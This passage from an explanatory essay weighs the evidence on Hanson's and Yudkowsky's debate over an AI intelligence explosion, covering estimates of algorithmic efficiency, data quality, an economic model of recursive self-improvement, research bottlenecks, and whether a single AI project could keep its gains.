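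The figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the experimental transformers had at most 29 million parameters and most of the 352-fold gain comes from extending a trend to much larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the trends by 25% either way, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the counted progress. But the total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team found for 2012 to 2023, and the gap could include many small improvements. The experiments also measured only how well networks predict text, not how many kinds of task they can do.

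The results support Hanson's other claim, that software progress depends on hardware. When an architecture's advantage grows with compute, the growth can be mistaken for a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a refinement that makes transformers about twice as efficient at any scale. A series of ever larger models with this refinement appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but remains only about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size.

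#### Better data

Better training data is the main rival explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in training text. In 2019, a standard open collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

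Patel and Han's results suggest, on a reading they call naive, that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, data quality may also account for most software progress, but relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

Data partly fits both sides' views. A better filter is a single program that can improve the material from which a network learns everything. But the text contains millions of separate facts and examples that people wrote down over many years. Hanson insisted in the debate that a mind needs "lots of good content" as well as good structure. He was right, though he underestimated how much of the content a network could absorb by itself.

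### AI that speeds up AI research

Improving everything at once isn't necessary for a feedback loop. AI only has to improve at the tasks that produce better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong this loop is. Their condition for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers is

$$r \times u \times s > 1.$$

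Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. The number $u$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $s$ is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7).

Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. They took $s$ to be 6.5 from Epoch's estimates. The condition then requires $u$ to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They roughly estimated $u$ at 9% from reported gains in engineers' productivity.

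At these values, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would add about 7 points to the index, which would nearly double research productivity. But productivity would have to triple to keep progress at the same rate, because each further gain takes more research. The product of the three numbers is about 0.59, which corresponds to Yudkowsky's $k$. A 1% gain leads to a further gain of 0.59%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. So AI would considerably amplify progress from outside the loop, but improvement would slow down without that outside progress.

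#### How firm the estimate is

The answer depends heavily on numbers that are poorly known. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite one estimate of tenfold. With that figure and the others unchanged, $r$ would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, $r$ would be lower and the threshold higher. This may have happened, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

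Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second method, which suggests the loop may be weaker than they estimated. Older data suggest that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of the AI model. To get $u$, we multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. If the share were 20%, $u$ would be only 3–6%. AI companies don't publish the share, so outsiders can't check it.

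Direct reports of AI's usefulness are also hard to interpret. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report that engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The trend is clearly upward, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

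*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to argue that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, so fast progress alone would not show that AI had crossed the threshold. A system could also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. The lack of an explosion so far is therefore only weak evidence that Hanson was right.

#### When AI can improve only one part

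Cunningham and colleagues also consider what happens if AI can improve only one part of its own training. Suppose training requires two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training overall 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process used no compute, training would be only twice as efficient, because the first would still use as much compute as before.

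Improving one component could therefore produce a burst of progress that soon stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the component that has become the bottleneck. This is the best support that current work on self-improvement offers for Hanson's claim, and it doesn't require modules to vary independently.

Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as in making a trained model run faster. It may help less with architecture, the source of the largest gains in Gundlach's breakdown, because testing a new design requires training runs that use a lot of compute.

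Research might also run short of compute or data. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If experiments are essential, a thousand AI researchers might not achieve much more than a hundred could with the same computers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

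A loop that improves AI research does not necessarily improve AI's other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with algorithms, from broad ones, which help with economically valuable work in general. AI might become extremely good at research tasks with clear right answers while improving slowly at other tasks. This would be the normal result in Epoch's contingent world. In its deep world, gains made for research would carry over to everything, so the distinction would matter much less.

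### Whether one project could keep the gains

Whether an explosion in AI research would let one project outrun everyone else depends partly on how far its improvements spread. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor can get ahead. The lead is larger if success depends on a few crucial choices or if early winners gain resources that help them win again. It is smaller if information leaks or competitors need each other's products.

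The transformer came close to Hanson's idea of a crucial choice, but its inventors published it, and competing companies built on it. A large improvement in one place therefore made many companies' models more capable without putting any one company far ahead.

In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, though, the transformer's advantage was modest with little compute and large with a lot. Big companies therefore gained much more from it than small ones, even though everyone could read about it. This supports Hanson's doubts about small projects, but the same effect could also help a large company keep its lead.

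AI companies can rent out access to a model while keeping its weights and training methods secret, which partly avoids the loss of revenue that Hanson argued secrecy would cause. Customers then pay for the improvement without being able to build on it directly. A company can also use a model in its own research before offering it to anyone else. The feedback might then be stronger inside the company than outside, which would undermine Hanson's assumption that competitors benefit almost as much.

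Money also creates a feedback loop. Better AI earns or attracts money, which buys more computers and data, which make AI better still. J Storrs Hall, an AI writer who agreed with Hanson that a sudden explosion was unlikely, commented on Muehlhauser's page in 2016 that AI would attract huge investment once people saw it work, as aviation had. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model. It could make progress accelerate even if AI were not very good at research. But it would take longer and depend on suppliers and investors throughout the economy, so it would look quite different from a small project taking over the world in weeks.

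### How Hanson's expectations have fared

Hanson's main conclusion has held up so far. No small project has used self-improvement to overtake the rest of the world. Progress has required resources that few organisations can afford, and the compute used to train notable models has grown four- or fivefold each year since 2010. His view that software improvements depend on hardware also looks better supported than in 2014, since the largest known improvement in efficiency needs a lot of compute to have its full effect.

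His view of architecture fits the evidence poorly, if Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right. His expectations about learning also fit poorly. In the 2008 debate, he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. This approach has since produced language models with much broader ability than his picture of hand-built modules would lead us to expect, although they do not match people at everything and their developers no longer rely on raw data alone.

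Hanson's worst prediction was the timescale. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Twelve years later, AI models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours for certain optimisation problems from AI research, according to company documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The same models do poorly on complex debugging, so they do not yet match researchers in every part of the job. But they already rival people at some demanding tasks, including some that Hanson thought software was particularly bad at, such as making better software.

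This error doesn't refute Hanson's argument about modules, which implies nothing about how quickly people can improve them. The estimate of centuries seems to have come from extrapolating earlier progress in AI. In *AI Architecture*, he still called such extrapolation the best basis for forecasts.
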